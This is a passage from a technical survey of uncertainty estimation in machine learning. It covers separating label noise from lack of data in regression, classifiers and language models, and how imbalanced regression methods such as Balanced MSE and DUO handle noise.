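The excess is larger in the last column because the prediction's error is less closely related to the noise, which lowers the true correlation. Most methods are close to the true correlation when compared against the spread alone, so entanglement was less severe than earlier work had suggested. A small excess does not mean the estimates are accurate, though. SNGP-Het's estimates were more entangled than the deep ensemble's but tracked the true values better.

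The evidential methods have this excess because they estimate lack of data by dividing the noise estimate by ν. If ν barely changes between inputs, as happened with the boosted trees, the two estimates rank the inputs in the same order.

Natural parameters may add entanglement in a similar way, because the mean is η₁ times the variance. If the networks in an ensemble agree on the variance but their values of η₁ have a standard deviation of 0.1, their means have a standard deviation of 0.1 where the variance is 1 and 2.5 where it is 25. Wizgall and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, because natural parameters did not increase entanglement for dropout.

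### Spectral normalisation

Representation collapse can also make a network underestimate its lack of data, because an unfamiliar input may get the same features as a familiar one. Spectral normalisation limits this by scaling down a layer's weights whenever the layer could stretch the difference between two inputs by more than a chosen factor. It works with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. If the block's output before this addition can change by at most half as much as its input, two inputs that are 1 apart will be between 0.5 and 1.5 apart after it.

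SNGP-Het, which uses spectral normalisation, had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the true lack of data, compared with 0.38 for a similar method that doesn't. The two methods also approximate the Gaussian process differently, so Wizgall and colleagues tested spectral normalisation separately on eight neural-network methods. As a control, they retrained the same networks with a strong penalty on the weights.

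Spectral normalisation better preserved the distances between nearby inputs in all eight methods, while the penalty barely changed them. In the four methods that estimate lack of data from a single network's features, spectral normalisation raised the rank correlation with the true lack of data by 0.10 to 0.11, and the penalty raised it by at most half as much. Ensembles and dropout did not improve, because their estimates come from disagreement between networks or between runs. One method, which samples weights from the later steps of training, got worse.

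Preserving distances seems to explain the gains of the two methods that use a Laplace approximation. Their gains were larger for deeper networks, which preserve distances less well on their own. The other two, evidential regression and DEUP, also improved, but their gains were not related to how much better the networks preserved distances, and why they improved is unknown. The networks had at most four residual blocks, so the benefit for much deeper networks remains a guess.

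### What "reducible" means

The methods disagree partly because researchers disagree about what to estimate. Kendall and Gal's widely cited definition describes epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that can be "explained away given enough data". But it is usually measured by how much knowing the true function would reduce the uncertainty. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both. In the coin example, knowing the hidden bit would remove all the uncertainty at input 1, so by the usual measure it comes from lack of data. But no number of examples at input 0 reduces it, so by Kendall and Gal's definition it is noise.

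Young replaces the two categories with three: noise, a lack of data that more of the same data would fix, and a lack that only a different kind of data would fix. More readings at 20°C address the second, but an engineer may have to heat the tank to address the third.

New data can move uncertainty from one category to the other. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and hides them, and the task is to predict the second. Seeing the first coin would not help, so the uncertainty is all noise. If an honest observer then reveals that the coins match, the second is still equally likely to be heads or tails, but seeing the first would settle it, so the uncertainty now comes from lack of data. In one of Young's simulations, the uncertainty from lack of data at a point outside the training range rose steadily from 0.0115 to 0.0145 as the number of examples inside the range grew from 2 to 32.

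One reply is that nobody takes the definition literally and that "reducible" means reducible by some kind of data. Young accepts that this repairs the definition, but points out that many systems follow the literal version by collecting more of the same data when uncertainty is high. Researchers also often validate a method by showing that its uncertainty estimate shrinks as the dataset grows.

Overparameterised networks cause a different problem. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that their weights can remain uncertain even with unlimited data. Suppose the true function is max(x, 0). One hidden unit with input and output weights of 1 reproduces it. Two units can also reproduce it, with both weights equal to 0.6 in one unit and 0.8 in the other, because 0.36 max(x, 0) + 0.64 max(x, 0) = max(x, 0). The penalty on the squared weights is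 2 for either network. Infinitely many other splits work equally well, so no amount of data can identify the weights. But they all give the same prediction, so the disagreement between predictions is zero.

Part of the uncertainty is irreducible if lack of data means uncertainty about the weights, but in this example it vanishes if lack of data means uncertainty about the function. For someone who only wants to predict the tank's pressure, uncertainty about the function is what matters. Rügamer's exact results are for networks with one hidden layer, although similar redundancy exists in deeper ones.

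### Competing definitions

Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, observe that neither uncertainty from noise nor uncertainty from lack of data has an agreed formal definition. They propose defining both through the expected loss. Uncertainty from noise is the loss that remains when the prediction is the true distribution, and uncertainty from lack of data is the extra loss of the actual prediction. They worked with classification, but the idea also applies to squared error.

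An example shows how far the definitions can differ. Suppose a network predicts 10 where the true signal is 13. The functions that remain plausible given the training data average 12 at this input, with a variance of 1. Networks trained on fresh datasets of the same size would predict 11 on average, with a variance of 2.

| Definition of lack of data | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the plausible functions | 1 | 1 |
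| Extra loss of this prediction (Kotelevskii and Panov) | (13 − 10)² | 9 |
| Bias plus variance over fresh datasets (Jiménez and colleagues) | (13 − 11)² + 2 | 6 |
| Expected extra loss over the plausible functions (Wizgall and colleagues) | 1 + (12 − 10)² | 5 |

The first value doesn't depend on the network's prediction, so it would be 1 even if the network predicted 100. The second would be zero if the network happened to predict 13, even with no data nearby. Wizgall and colleagues object that nothing in the data would have shown that this prediction was right. They also object that the third averages over datasets nobody collected, although it includes a bias that the training procedure produces every time. The fourth includes both the limited data and the error of the actual prediction, but it requires a prior that describes how the real signal arose. The benchmark can supply one because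 it generates its own signals.

With real data, the true signal and the correct prior are both unknown. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that a complete estimate of lack of data is unattainable. *Can we trust our models?* (2026), which deals with classification, argues that this conclusion is too broad, because a model's estimates can be trusted locally if its uncertainty about the true probabilities is calibrated. But it also proves that the spread of such a model's predictions cannot include its bias. Someone who relies on this spread therefore still has to check for bias in another way, for example with repeated readings at the same input.

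## Noise in class labels and in text

In regression, a mean of 134 kilopascals is compatible with any noise level, so a network needs another output for the variance. A classifier doesn't need one, because its class probabilities specify the whole distribution, however many classes there are. Suppose the tank has an alarm that trips on 70% of the occasions when the wall reaches 120°C, and an engineer records each trip as 1 and each failure to trip as 0. The records average 0.7, so their variance must be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

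Classifiers train on cross-entropy, which is the NLL for classes. If the true probabilities at some input are pₖ and the network outputs qₖ, the average loss there is

−Σₖ pₖ log qₖ,

which is lowest when every qₖ equals pₖ. The loss that remains is the entropy of the true distribution, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ. Entropy is zero when one class is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. For the alarm it is 0.61.

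Classifiers also avoid the slow learning that a predicted variance causes. The gradient for a class score is the predicted probability minus the label, which is 1 for the observed class and 0 for the others. This gradient isn't divided by a variance, so an example that the network currently predicts badly is not down-weighted.

Other failures carry over from regression. An overparameterised classifier can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, by pushing its probabilities to 0 or 1, which shrinks the noise estimate to zero. Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides all the scores by one constant fitted on held-out data. The probabilities also merge different sources of noise. If labellers write "dog" on 10% of clear photographs of cats, the best output for such a photograph is a 0.9 probability of "cat". Blurred photographs that show a cat nine times out of ten get the same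 output.

### The noise implied by softmax

Most classifiers calculate a score μₖ for each class and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

qₖ = exp(μₖ) / Σⱼ exp(μⱼ).

Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2021) explain in *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* that the softmax formula already implies one kind of noise. Suppose a labeller adds a random number to each score and chooses the class with the largest total. If the random numbers are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a variance of about 1.64, the chance of choosing class k is exactly qₖ. Using softmax therefore amounts to assuming that the noise in every score is independent and equally large, whatever the image shows.

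That assumption fits photographs of dogs badly, because people may confuse one breed with another but won't label a dog an elephant. Collier and colleagues replaced the Gumbel noise with Gaussian noise whose size and correlations the network predicts for each image. For two similar breeds, the Appenzeller and the EntleBucher, the learned noise had an average covariance of −0.24. A draw that raises one breed's score therefore tends to lower the other's, so the label switches between them more often than with independent noise of the same size.

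No exact formula gives the class probabilities under this noise. The network draws the noise many times, applies softmax to each set of noisy scores and averages the results. Storing every correlation among 1,000 classes would take about 500,000 numbers per image, so Collier and colleagues used an approximation that needs 16,000.

On ImageNet, a collection of over 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, an ordinary network named the right class for 76.7% of the validation images, a network with independent Gaussian noise for 78.7%, and one with correlated noise for 79.3%. Tripling the training time added 0.2 percentage points to the ordinary network's accuracy and 0.8 to the correlated-noise network's. The paper attributes this difference to less overfitting of wrong labels. On WebVision, whose labels come automatically from text found near the images, the gain was only 0.5 points.

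The extra noise doesn't let the network express any new distribution for a single image. If two scores differ by 2 and the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of 4, the class with the higher score wins 69% of the time. Plain softmax gives the same 69% when the scores differ by 0.8. So the benefit must come from what the network learns, probably because it can attribute a doubtful label to noise instead of distorting the scores. The evidence that the learned correlations match real labelling errors is only qualitative.

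### Dividing the entropy

A probability of one half can mean a fair coin or an unfamiliar input. To tell these apart, researchers again compare several predictions for the same input, from an ensemble or from repeated random runs, and divide the entropy instead of the variance:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information.

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. The expected entropy is the average of the models' own entropies, and it estimates the noise. The mutual information is the total minus the expected entropy, and it estimates the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. It measures how much one would learn about the label, on average, by finding out which model made the prediction. The table shows an example with two models and two classes, A and B.

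| Probabilities of A from the two models | Total entropy | Expected entropy (noise) | Mutual information (lack of data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The average prediction is one half in every row, so the rows differ only in how much the models disagree. If neither model was trained on anything like the input and both output one half, the division counts all the uncertainty as noise, just as a bias shared by the models in a regression ensemble can be counted as noise.

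Unlike variance, entropy has a maximum. With two classes, total entropy can't exceed 0.693 nats, so if an input's noise estimate is at that maximum, its lack-of-data estimate must be zero, however little data the models have seen.

Small ensembles also limit how low the noise estimate can go. Suppose two networks give class B an average probability of 5%, for a total entropy of 0.199. The noise estimate, which is the networks' expected entropy, is lowest when one network is certain of A and the other gives B a probability of 10%. It is then 0.163, so at least 82% of the uncertainty counts as noise. With 20 networks, the estimate could be zero, because 19 could be certain of A and one certain of B.

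Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) proved in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* where the boundary of the impossible values lies for two classes, and conjectured that it has the same form for more. With N networks, the boundary affects only noise estimates of up to log(2)/N, which is 0.35 for two networks and 0.07 for ten. This matters for large networks because they make confident predictions, so many of their noise estimates fall in that range. On small image datasets, the share of total entropy attributed to lack of data fell to about 20% for the largest networks, and adding networks to the ensemble raised it. Christensen and colleagues regard the boundary as one of several causes of the decline in larger networks.

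A single number for lack of data also hides which classes the models disagree about. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) approximate the mutual information by a sum over classes, in which class k contributes

(variance of its probability across models) / (2 × its average probability).

For the predictions 0.9 and 0.1, each class contributes 0.16/(2 × 0.5) = 0.16, and the sum of 0.32 is somewhat below the exact 0.368. Dividing by the average matters for rare classes, because a probability that averages 0.01 can't have a variance above 0.0099 even when the models disagree completely.

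Toure and Stephens applied this to photographs of retinas, where missing severe disease is worse than a false alarm. They sent a doctor the 20% of cases with the most disagreement about the severe grades. Among the severe cases that remained, the network classed 30.2% as safe, compared with 33.9% when they chose cases by mutual information. When they used dropout instead of their Bayesian network, the disagreement measure lost almost all its advantage.

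### Tests on ImageNet

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), the largest early test, compared 18 methods on ImageNet, starting from networks already trained on it, and the results were discouraging. Twelve of the methods produce several predictions per image, so their entropy can be divided into a noise estimate and a lack-of-data estimate. For all twelve, the two estimates ranked the images in a similar order, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99.

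Some correlation between the estimates of noise and of lack of data is justified, as the work on excess entanglement in regression showed. ImageNet has relatively few images with ambiguous labels, so networks also lack data about them. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45, but they calculated it from the models' own estimates of lack of data, so the true figure could be higher.

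One pair looked promising, the Mahalanobis method and the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier. The Mahalanobis method scores an image by how far its features lie from those of the training images. Its scores were unrelated to label noise, were the best at detecting corrupted photographs, and had a correlation of only 0.15 with the classifier's uncertainty. However, the method had been trained on the same corruptions, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption became more severe.

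### Changing the noise and the amount of data separately

In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) changed one cause of uncertainty at a time, because a correlation can't show whether an estimate responds to the wrong cause. They trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only the lack-of-data estimate. They also shuffled between 0% and 100% of the training labels, which should change only the noise estimate. They used the loss of accuracy in each experiment as a stand-in for the true change in uncertainty.

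On photographs, clothing images, wines and brain signals, the noise estimates followed the shuffled labels well. But they also changed with dataset size. For an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the noise estimate rose as the training set grew, and its correlation with the error rate was −0.90. The likely reason is overfitting. De Jong and colleagues trained for more passes on the smaller sets, so the networks probably fitted every label and became too confident on new images.

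The researchers summarised the results in a score that is zero for perfect separation. Averaged over the four datasets, methods that divided the entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.46. An alternative predicts a mean and a variance for each class score, as in a mean-variance network, and then uses the law of total variance. It scored worse, between 0.51 and 0.73, because its lack-of-data estimate rose when the researchers shuffled labels.

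The test is slightly too strict, because a correct lack-of-data estimate should rise somewhat when labels are shuffled. Shuffled labels give less information about the classes, just as noisier readings give less information about the tank's average pressure.

An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet came closest to passing. Its lack-of-data estimate had a correlation of about 0.97 with the error rate when the amount of data changed, but only 0.015 when the labels changed. Its noise estimate failed because its correlation in the data-size test was 0.95 when it should have been near zero.

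Results were much worse for three networks that started from the same pretrained weights before training on CIFAR-10. The networks hardly disagreed, and each estimate responded to the wrong cause with a correlation above 0.9. Toure and Stephens independently found the same pattern. They replaced 10 to 50% of the training labels at random and divided the percentage rise in the lack-of-data estimate by the percentage rise in the noise estimate. The ratio was below 0.05 for their main Bayesian network, trained from start to finish, and between 0.74 and 1.97 when they froze a pretrained network and trained only a Bayesian final part. Their two CIFAR-10 networks also differed in architecture, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

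Both groups suggest that pretraining contributed to the high correlations in the 2024 benchmark. Pretraining can't be the full explanation, because Mucsányi and colleagues also found correlations of at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10, where they trained the models from scratch, according to de Jong and colleagues.

### Comparing noise estimates with human disagreement

Shuffled labels are artificial noise. For natural noise, the best available reference is how much people disagree when they label the same example. Mucsányi and colleagues measured this disagreement as the entropy of several human labels for each ImageNet photograph. Its rank correlation with the predicted uncertainty was between 0.37 and 0.46 for almost every method, including the ordinary classifier, so elaborate methods gained little over plain class probabilities.

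Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Mukherjee and colleagues gave each concept five predictors, whose disagreement estimates the uncertainty due to lack of data, and a separate output that estimates the noise. On restaurant reviews, the noise output had a rank correlation of 0.785 with the human annotations, compared with 0.356 for the best competing method.

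They had trained that output on the annotators' disagreement, which the competing methods did not receive. Without those labels, the correlation fell to 0.523 with a loss like the one for mean-variance networks, and to 0.356 with no noise output at all. Even with the trained output, the correlation was only 0.18 to 0.20 on an emotion dataset and 0.40 to 0.46 on a hate speech dataset, both of which have several human labels per example.

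The restaurant figure uses the share of annotators who answered "unknown", which is slightly different from disagreement. If a review never mentions how noisy the restaurant is, they may all answer "unknown" and agree completely. The correlation was highest for noise level, the concept with the most "unknown" answers. The result shows that a network can learn to predict this kind of ambiguity from examples of it, which is easier than finding it in ordinary labels.

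### What the entropy of the next word contains

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It outputs a probability for every possible next token. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) splits the model's average loss on a token into the entropy of the true distribution, which is noise, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution from the true one, which is lack of knowledge.

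The entropy of a model's prediction doesn't separate noise from lack of knowledge. If a model completes "Vänern is the largest lake in" with "Sweden" and "Norway" at probability one half each, its entropy is 0.69 nats, all of it from lack of knowledge, because only "Sweden" is right. If a model completes "The fair coin landed on" with "heads" and "tails" at one half each, its entropy is the same, but all of it comes from noise.

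*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) shows that even a perfectly calibrated model's average entropy is the sum of the noise in the text and the information in the context that the model fails to use. For example, a model that ignores the context and always outputs the overall frequencies of words is perfectly calibrated, but nearly all its avoidable loss comes from lack of knowledge. The paper estimates the noise in recent web text at about 0.32 per byte, with a plausible range of 0.26 to 0.33, by comparing the losses of models of different sizes.

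Ensembles only partly separate noise from what the models haven't learned, because models of the same size miss many of the same things, and the expected entropy counts these shared errors as noise. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how this changes with size, using public models and smaller ones they trained themselves. Making the models ten times larger reduced their disagreement by 17 to 37%, depending on the family, and their shared errors by 32 to 53%. Disagreement therefore accounts for a growing share of what larger models lack, though how fast that share grows depends on the estimate of the noise, which is uncertain.

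They also found that ensemble members must train separately almost from the beginning. Two models that share the first half of their training disagree about 63% less than independent models would. This fits de Jong and colleagues' finding that classifiers with the same pretrained weights disagree very little.

Training several large models takes a lot of compute, so other methods vary the question. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that generates several clarified versions of a question and gives each to the same model. For "Who won the World Cup?", the versions might name different sports and years. If the model answers each version confidently but the answers differ between versions, the question was ambiguous. Disagreement between versions counts as noise, and the entropy that remains within each version counts as lack of knowledge,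 which is the opposite of the rule for an ensemble of models.

High entropy over tokens may also reflect only a choice of phrasing, since "Paris" and "It is Paris" are different token sequences with the same meaning. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes semantic entropy, a 2023 method that addresses this problem. A program samples several answers, groups those that imply each other and calculates the entropy over the groups. This removes the effect of phrasing but doesn't show whether the remaining uncertainty comes from an ambiguous question or from gaps in what the model has learned.

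Separating noise from lack of data adds little for some purposes. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) calculated three measures at every token while small models worked through school mathematics and logic problems. Two estimate noise, one from the entropy and the other from the probability of the chosen token. The third estimates lack of data from how strongly that token's probability depends on the model's weights. How these measures changed during a solution predicted whether the answer would be right, ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one up to 81% of the time. Each noise measure alone reached about 78%, and the lack-of-data measure did slightly worse.

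### Estimates inside language models

A model's hidden units might separate noise from lack of knowledge better than its output does. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tested this by using a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. When a small model was uncertain about a token, they counted its uncertainty as lack of knowledge if the large model was confident, and as noise if the large model was also uncertain.

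They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict this label from the small model's hidden values alone. They compared tokens on which the small model had similar entropy, so the probe couldn't succeed just by measuring the small model's uncertainty. Probes on a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights ranked the tokens correctly more than 90% of the time on Wikipedia articles, and more than 80% on computer code that the probes had not trained on. Middle layers usually worked best, as they did for the frozen molecular networks. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that when the large model also lacks the relevant knowledge, the labels count its uncertainty as noise.

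A second method needs no training. It adds one of the small model's guesses to the prompt and repeats the original text. A model that is uncertain because it lacks knowledge tends to copy the guess. If it is uncertain because many continuations are reasonable, seeing one of them should change its prediction less. The method distinguished these two cases better than chance.

Later work shows the limits of such probes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that, at larger model sizes, disagreement within an ensemble was better than a similar probe at identifying where a model fell short of a stronger one. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) reports that clear and ambiguous versions of the same medical question form separate groups in the hidden layers of a 7-billion-weight model, and offers this as initial evidence that noise has its own linear direction. But ambiguous questions may also differ in length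 or wording, and a linear classifier could be detecting that instead. In a mathematical example from *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), all the sampled answers gave the same wrong result, so semantic entropy was low, yet the hidden state lay near the direction associated with uncertainty.

Some hidden units control the model's confidence. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer of models with up to 7 billion weights. These units add large values in directions that have almost no direct effect on the token scores. Just before calculating the scores, the network rescales all its hidden values to a standard size. The added values make the total larger, so the rescaling shrinks the other values and therefore the scores. If three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, the top one has a probability of 87%.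 Halving the scores lowers it to 67% without changing the order of the tokens.

Stolfo and colleagues also found units that shift the output towards the overall frequencies of words, which the model falls back on when the context gives little help. Both types of unit adjust the total spread of the prediction, but neither shows that the model estimates noise separately from its own lack of knowledge.

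### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A language model can express randomness by writing out a distribution or by giving varied answers over many runs. The two often don't match, as the title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) states. For example, if a model writes that 70% of people would choose tea, but 95% of its simulated answers are "tea", the variance estimated from the samples would be about 0.05 instead of the 0.21 implied by the written distribution.

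In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which compared models' predictions with real people's answers, most general-purpose models were more accurate when they wrote out the distribution for a population than when they simulated its members one at a time. Models that did well at one task tended to do well at the other, except those trained on data about human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating people and last at describing the distribution.

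Training can narrow the gap. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to sample from the distributions it states. It measured the gap by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal, which is 0.25 in the tea example. On new types of task, the average distance beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance fell from about 0.59 to 0.376, a reduction of 36%. No method without training reduced it by more than 19%. Asking the model to list outcomes with probabilities and having a program draw from the list reduced it by at most 12%, although other researchers report that this works better in much larger models. Using a larger model without the training did not help.

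## When the training data are noisy and unevenly distributed

Training data can be uneven because some inputs are rare, as when operators seldom run the tank above 100°C. Target values can also be rare, as when a set of face photographs for predicting age contains thousands of 35-year-olds and only a handful of 85-year-olds. Before making a prediction, an engineer can tell whether the input is unusual but not whether the target is, because the target is unknown. Both kinds of rarity can distort a noise estimate, and noise makes both harder to correct.

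### Smoothing where inputs are rare

A penalty on a network's weights favours smooth curves, and the training examples pull the curve towards the targets. Where examples are few, the pull is weak and the penalty wins. The field theory behind the phase diagram of Wong-Toi and colleagues puts this into equations. Let p(x) be the density of the training inputs at x. The conditions for the best mean μ and precision Λ (1 divided by the variance) are then

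Λ(μ − y) = 2a μ″/p(x)

(μ − y)² = 1/Λ + 4b Λ″/p(x),

where a and b are the strengths of the two penalties. Since the density divides both penalties, a region with a tenth of the density gets ten times the smoothing.

This can turn signal into apparent noise. Suppose a valve on the tank opens and closes as the temperature rises, so the average pressure ripples 10 kilopascals above and below its trend. The noise variance is 4 everywhere. If the ripple has the shape sin(kx) and the predicted variance is σ², the first equation implies that the mean misses a fraction s/(1 + s) of the ripple, where

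s = 2ak²σ²/p(x).

Suppose s is 0.05 where readings are common and the predicted variance is correct. The mean there misses about 5% of the ripple, or 0.5 kilopascals. Where readings are a tenth as common, s is 0.5 and the mean misses a third of the ripple. This adds about 5.6 to the average squared residual, raising the best variance from 4 to about 9.6. But s grows with the predicted variance, so the larger variance flattens the mean further, which raises the variance again. If the predicted variance follows the local average of the squared residuals, it settles at about 38, with 83% of the ripple missing from the mean. Where readings are common, it settles at 4.1.

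The penalty on the precision discourages the predicted noise from changing with temperature, and this effect is also ten times stronger where readings are a tenth as dense. If the true variance rises from 1 to 25 over a range with few readings, the network may flatten that rise and predict too little noise.

The factor of 1/p(x) depends on whether the density multiplies the penalties. In the loss that Wong-Toi and colleagues print, it multiplies both the penalties and the NLL. Differentiating that loss gives 2a(μ″ + μ′p′/p) on the right of the first equation, so the density matters only where it changes. Their published equations follow if the penalties instead count every part of the input range equally. That version is probably closer to a real network, since a penalty on the network's weights doesn't depend on where the training inputs lie. But their numerical solutions used evenly spaced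 inputs, so they don't test the effect of density.

### Overfitting where inputs are rare

A flexible network underestimates the noise, most severely where the data are sparsest. Suppose its mean at 120°C is in effect the average of the n nearest readings, which have a noise variance of 25. The average squared residual on those readings is 25(1 − 1/n), which is 24.5 for 50 readings, 12.5 for two and zero for one. In statistics, the leverage h is the share of the prediction at a training input that comes from that example's own target. Here h is 1/n, and dividing each squared residual by 1 − h restores the average of 25 if there are at least two readings.

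Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, used leverage to estimate how much a network's prediction would change if it had trained on different data. They treated the trained network as a linear model in the neighbourhood of its final weights, so that each prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets. They then compared two estimators:

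- Ho assumes constant noise. It averages the squared residuals over the whole training set and multiplies the result by the sum of the squared weights.
- HeC3 gives each example its own squared residual, after dividing the residual by 1 − h. In a linear regression, this is the residual the model would have had without that example.

Suppose the prediction at 120°C is the average of two hot readings, each with a noise variance of 25, and the squared residuals average 2 over a training set of mostly cool readings. The true variance of that prediction is 25/2 = 12.5. Ho gives 2/2 = 1. HeC3 gives 25 on average, a cautious overestimate, because it compares each hot reading with only one other.

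The true variance in each test came from networks trained on 100 fresh datasets drawn from the curve sin(x)/x with added noise. When the noise was constant and the inputs followed a bell curve, both estimators, Ho and HeC3, worked. When the noise was concentrated near x = 0, Ho gave too little uncertainty there and too much elsewhere. In the third test, the noise was constant but examples near zero were scarce. Ho severely underestimated the uncertainty there, while HeC3 stayed close to the true value. Ho's assumption of constant noise can't explain this failure, because the noise was constant. Ho treats the training inputs as fixed and measures only how the fitted curve would vary if the targets were drawn again. Where examples are scarce, the curve also depends on which inputs happened to be drawn.

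They also used the two estimators together to tell noise from missing data. In image datasets of digits and clothing, they gave one group of images random labels and removed another group from the training data. The ratio of HeC3 to Ho ranked an image from the noisy group above other images 97% of the time for digits and 99% for clothing. The missing group was harder to find, as neither estimator ranked its images correctly more than about 80% of the time on digits or 69% on clothing, and the clothing results varied widely between runs. Entirely random labels are extreme noise, so milder errors would presumably be harder to find.

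Both estimators measure the variance of the prediction, not the noise in the targets. Noisy targets and a shortage of examples both raise that variance, so only comparing the two estimates helps identify the cause.

### Why squared error avoids rare targets

Imbalanced regression is the task of predicting a continuous target when some of its values are rare. Networks trained on squared error tend to predict values too close to the common ones. *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) traces this to the distribution of the training targets.

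Suppose the ages in the training data follow a bell curve with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 10. One photograph suggests an age of 75, with a standard deviation of 5. If all ages were equally common, the best prediction would be 75. But 67-year-olds are far more common than 75-year-olds in the training data, and some of them look just like the person in the photograph. Weighting the photograph's estimate and the mean of the training data by the inverse of their variances gives an average age of (4 × 75 + 35)/5 = 67. A network trained on squared error therefore predicts 67.

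The size of this error depends on the noise. If the photograph is blurred and the standard deviation is 10, the average is 55. If the photograph shows the age exactly, the average is 75, no matter how rare 75-year-olds are. A network that has learned a noise-free target has nothing to correct, so the shift towards common values comes from noise and imbalance together.

Whether 67 is a mistake depends on what the prediction is for. In the population that supplied the training data, 67 is the average target for that input, which is the signal. The target in imbalanced regression is instead 75, the average in an imaginary population with equal numbers of every age. An engineer who cares most about rare, dangerous pressures may prefer an average weighted this way, but it isn't the mean as defined in the rest of the literature on noise estimation.

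### What reweighting does to noise

The simplest remedy is to multiply each example's loss by the inverse of its target's frequency. In the age example, a 75-year-old then gets e⁸, or about 3,000, times the weight of a 35-year-old. With unlimited data, the prediction becomes 75, as it should, but with real data a few examples dominate the training. A 35-year-old whom a clerk mistakenly recorded as 75 also gets that weight.

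Giving rare examples more weight amplifies noise further when those examples are also noisier. Suppose a network fits a single offset to 100 common readings with a noise variance of 1 and one rare reading with a noise variance of 25. With equal weights, the error variance of the offset is 125/101², or about 0.012. With inverse-frequency weights of 1 and 100, it is 6.25, about 500 times larger. Inverse-variance weighting would give the rare reading a weight of only 0.04, compared with 1 for each common reading, so the two schemes conflict when the rare examples are also the noisy ones.

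Practical methods use less extreme weights. Weighting by the square root of the inverse frequency gives the rare reading a weight of 10 and the offset an error variance of about 0.21. Label distribution smoothing (LDS) averages the counts over neighbouring target values before computing the weights, so that one empty stretch of ages doesn't produce a very large weight.

Ren and colleagues tested reweighting on a straight line with noisy targets and an increasingly skewed distribution. Reweighting came closer to the true line than ordinary squared error did, but its error grew as the skew increased.

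### Balanced MSE and its noise scale

Instead of weighting examples, Ren and colleagues change what the network's output means. The output μ is the centre of the distribution that would apply if all targets were equally common. During training, the loss converts this distribution into the one expected under the actual training targets and takes its NLL. For a target y this gives

L = −log N(y; μ, σ²) + log ∫ N(t; μ, σ²) p(t) dt,

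where p(t) is the density of the training targets and N is the Gaussian density. The first term is ordinary squared error when σ is fixed. The second penalises predictions near common targets, which offsets the pull towards them. If all targets are equally common, it is constant and has no effect.

Calculating the integral requires a description of how the training targets are distributed. One version fits a mixture of Gaussians to the targets, which gives an exact formula for the integral. Another replaces the integral with an average over the targets in the current training batch, so the distribution doesn't have to be modeled in advance.

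The correction depends on the noise scale σ. For the photograph in the example, the loss is lowest where

(μ − 67)/σ² = (μ − 35)/(σ² + 100).

With the correct σ of 5, the solution is 75 years. With σ = 2 it is 68.3, so the correction is too weak, and with σ = 10 it is 99. Assuming twice the true noise can therefore turn an underestimate of eight years into an overestimate of 24.

Training can learn σ along with the weights because the loss is the NLL of a complete distribution. The training ages for photographs like this one have a variance of 20, and only σ = 5 reproduces it. The learned σ is therefore an estimate of the noise, but it is the same for all inputs. If it settles at 5 because most photographs are clear, the prediction for the blurred photograph moves from 55, its value under squared error, to only 60 instead of 75. Constant noise is a convenient assumption, but it is most likely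 to fail for unusual examples.

### DUO

DUO, the method in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, gives each example its own variance. The mean and the variance have separate losses:

L(mean) = ½(1 + w(y)⌊σ⌋)(y − μ)²

L(variance) = ½ log σ² + (y − ⌊μ⌋)²/(2σ²).

Here w(y) is the inverse frequency of the target's range and the brackets mark stop-gradients. The variance loss is the same as in the faithful network of Stirn and colleagues. The mean loss gives more weight to examples with a large predicted σ, whereas the ordinary NLL gives them less. Suppose w is 0.01 for a common age and 0.5 for a rare one, and the predicted standard deviations are 2 and 10. The ordinary NLL gives the common example 25 times the weight of the rare one, while DUO gives the rare example about six times the weight of the common one.

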